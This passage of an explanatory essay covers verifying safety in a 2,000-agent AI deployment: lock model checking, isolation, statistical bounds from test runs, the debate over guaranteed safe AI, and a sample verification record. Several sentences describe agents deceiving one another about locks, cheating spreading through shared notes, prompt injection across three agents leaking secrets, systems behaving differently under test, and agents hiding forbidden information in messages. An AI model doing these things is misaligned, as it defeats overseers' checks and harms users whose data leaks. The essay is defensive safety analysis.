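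Agents may also write the release scripts, and a time limit on each script makes it possible to check whether it performs a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every script must take about as long on some scripts as running them for the whole limit. In the worst case, analysing a script in advance therefore saves the team almost no time compared with running it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage.

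### Small groups, and what joins them together

The team could split its 2,000 agents into 1,000 pairs, each with its own lock, repository and service. If the pairs share nothing, no pair can change what another can do. Deleting all the other pairs' steps from a run of the deployment then leaves a valid run of one pair, so the two-agent check covers all 1,000 pairs. This works even for designs without a cutoff of two, such as the rule for clearing backlogs, which fails with three agents, because each pair has only two.

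The result covers only what happens inside each pair. If each pair can spend $1,000, the 1,000 pairs can spend $1 million in total, so the team has to enforce any limit on the total separately. The team also gives up most of the cooperation that may have been its reason for running 2,000 agents.

Shared memory breaks the isolation between pairs because the model of a pair assumes that only its two agents write to its files. If all pairs read one collection of notes, an agent in one pair can persuade an agent in another that a lock is stale. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a shared record in the same way.

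Shared tools connect groups in less obvious ways. If every pair uses the same test server, a busy server can leave a pair waiting forever, even though the model of that pair has no deadlock. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that tool descriptions and outputs can become hidden channels for controlling an agent. For example, one group could store text in a database that another group later reads as an instruction. When groups have to share a tool, each group's model can treat the tool's delays, refusals and answers as free choices.

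Groups of agents that never exchange a message can still fail on the same inputs if they use the same language model. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure among agents built on similar models monoculture collapse. The lock result for each pair still holds, because the checker already tried every combination of choices, but any claim that assumes independent failures is affected. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant safeguards fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. For n = 1,000, that is at most one case in a million. If both safeguards use the same language model and fail on the same inputs, it is at most one in 1,000.

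Failures with a common cause can also overwhelm the people who respond to them. If a new kind of input drives 1,000 pairs to their step limit within an hour, operators receive 1,000 halted jobs in that hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a failure mode in which oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

A team might instead leave the agents connected and test every pair. There are

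2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000

pairs. At one second each, the tests would take 23 days. A fault that needs three agents would still escape, and there are

2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 / 6 = 1,331,334,000

groups of three, which would take 42 years.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a danger that shows why checking agents in pairs is not enough. An agent system can leak secrets if it has private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Suppose one agent reads private mail, a second reads web pages and a third sends messages. The first and second cannot send anything out, the first and third receive no attacker's text, and the second and third have no secrets. Every pair therefore passes a test for leaks caused by web pages. When all three are connected, an attacker's instruction on a web page can reach the mail reader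 and cause it to pass a secret to the sender.

Agents that are interchangeable in the model need far fewer tests. If the 2,000 agents fall into ten roles and only the role matters, there are 55 kinds of pair and 220 kinds of triple to test. That is manageable, but testing every kind of triple doesn't cover groups of four, just as testing every kind of pair doesn't cover triples.

### What 3,000 clean runs allow

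Whatever the model leaves out, such as the content of the agents' work, the team can only sample. Suppose the agents complete 3,000 independent test runs, each a single job from start to finish, and reviewers find no harmful release. If the true failure rate per run is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

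A failure rate above 0.1% would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If each of the 2,000 agents completes five runs a day, a 0.1% failure rate means ten failures in 10,000 daily runs.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound per run | Failures still possible at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
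| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

As a rule of thumb, showing that failures happen less than once in a given period takes about three such periods with no failures. Showing that they happen less than once a year would therefore take about three years of production without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%, or 16 failures a day.

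Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same record shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. They add that the estimate may stop being true, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

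The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and runs of language-model agents often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each. If the task alone decides whether the agent fails, the team has 30 observations, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Between these extremes, statisticians often use the approximation

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275, and the bound is 1.1%, or roughly 110 failures a day.

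Runs also depend on each other if they share notes, use the same broken tool, or copy one another. For failures that agents cause together, the deployment is the unit to count, so an afternoon in which 2,000 connected agents finish 3,000 jobs is closer to one observation than to 3,000.

Test runs must also resemble real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise features found only in tests and behave differently there, in which case more runs of the same test would not help.

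### The dispute over guarantees for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone will never justify high confidence in powerful AI. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. For comparison, they note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, against less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

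Their scale for verifiers runs from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Formal proofs start at level 9, which a complete search of the two-agent lock would reach for its own small model. But their definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. A model of two agents and a lock file leaves out too much of a 2,000-agent deployment to meet that requirement, so even a level 9 proof would support only a narrow claim.

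Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. In Dickson's example, the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain failures of the onboard software. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest.

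In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing threats and examining each one, but supports keeping formal verification in a wider portfolio.

Ammann replies that the world model does not have to be exact, only an over-approximation. A monitor can then check for observations that contradict the model. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware", asks for a working demonstration, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last objection seems too strong, because the guarantee for the lock depends on the gate being the only route to the service, and the team would learn through monitoring if there were another.

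Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. This limit matters a great deal for agents that work by exchanging text. It is therefore fair to demand a demonstration for a claim about the whole deployment, but the lock already shows that one narrow rule can be modeled soundly and usefully.

Narrowing the rule can also replace an impossible proof with an easy one. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered in another comment on Ammann's post that a synthesis machine only has to refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list. Experts still have to decide correctly which sequences belong on that list.

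Such lists leave things out because, by Pérez-Acle's theorem, no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action and reject all the others. A gatekeeper can instead use a list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, but this rejects some harmless programs. In tests on small machines, the crude rule "no forbidden instruction anywhere in the program" accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. The theorem does not undermine the lock proof, which concerns one particular design.

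*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a check can certify a general system at one fixed moment, but that no algorithm can extend that result to the system after it changes itself. A deployment can avoid part of this problem if agents cannot alter the gate, the lock or their own permissions, and if people repeat the check whenever they change any of these.

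The main public programme for guaranteed safe AI has meanwhile changed its plans. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, had intended to pay for specialised AI systems that would use the programme's verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that many of the needed abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme widened its tools to cover areas such as auditable multi-agent systems, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

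In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, by then the programme's director, reported that £18 million had moved to the tools and judged timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers less likely than before. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranks formal verification ninth in importance, and expects AI coding agents to reduce the effort it takes. Easier proofs help more with Dickson's 20% than with the other 80%. As Ammann writes, trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

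### Safe systems from limited agents

Hyland and colleagues propose designing the deployment to be easier to verify. They would replace one agent that can do everything with a combination of agents whose information, computing power, permissions and tools are deliberately restricted. Each agent would have a contract specifying what it may receive, what it must produce and which tools it may call. A planner could be highly capable but unable to carry out its plans, and a harmful act that needs several abilities would have to pass through a point where software can inspect or block it.

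Contracts for the parts do not add up to a guarantee for the whole. Hyland and colleagues write this as

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

meaning that all n agents can keep their contracts P₁ to Pₙ while the system violates the global property G. The mail reader, web reader and sender could each keep a loosely written contract and still leak a secret together. The proposal therefore needs theorems about when local guarantees combine, and Hyland and colleagues list these as an open problem. Cutoff theorems and invariants already do this job for some simple rules, such as the lock's, but not for free text.

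Hyland and colleagues discuss objections to their plan. Interacting agents can be harder to predict than a single model. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may not divide into narrow parts. A coordinator with access to everything would bring back the powerful single agent that the design was meant to avoid, so Hyland and colleagues would limit the coordinator too. Agents might also hide forbidden information in permitted messages. The position paper reports no experiments, so how much safety this division adds, and how much useful work it prevents, still needs to be measured.

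### A one-page record

Anyone who relies on a bounded check should be able to see its limits without reading the model. The record below shows what a team could publish alongside a complete TLC search of the repaired lock. The entries for the gate and the test runs are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | As long as the lock and the gate work as specified and every release passes through the gate, no two agents release software at the same time |
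| Model | File, version and date. Each agent waits, deploys or reports, and taking the lock is a single action |
| Left out | Content of releases, elapsed time, crashes, changes to the group of agents |
| Property | No reachable state has two agents deploying. Not checked: whether every agent gets its turn |
| Bounds | Agents: 2. Locks: 1. Steps: no limit. Messages and retries: none in the model |
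| Tool and result | TLC, with version and settings. Search complete, 8 states, all within 4 steps of the start, no violation |
| Test of the check | With reading and writing as separate steps, the same settings find the violation in 4 steps |
| Extension to 2,000 agents | Invariant proved for any number of agents, with the proof file attached |
| Assumptions | Agents have no other route to the live service. Nobody clears a lock before its holder has stopped deploying |
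| Enforcement and monitoring | The gate blocks releases without the lock. Software compares the release log with the model every hour and halts all releases at the first mismatch |
| Test runs | 3,000 runs on 3,000 different tasks, no harmful release, 95% upper bound 0.1% per run |
| Valid until | Any change to the lock, gate or permissions. For the test runs, also any change to the language model, prompts, tools or workload |
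| Responsible | Name of the person who can stop the deployment |

The team should attach the model and settings so that others can repeat the search, which takes seconds for a model this small. Outsiders also need a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system that is running. Ammann's programme lists this problem as unsolved in general. As a first step, the team can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the gate's code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and let an auditor check that the copy in use has the same fingerprint.
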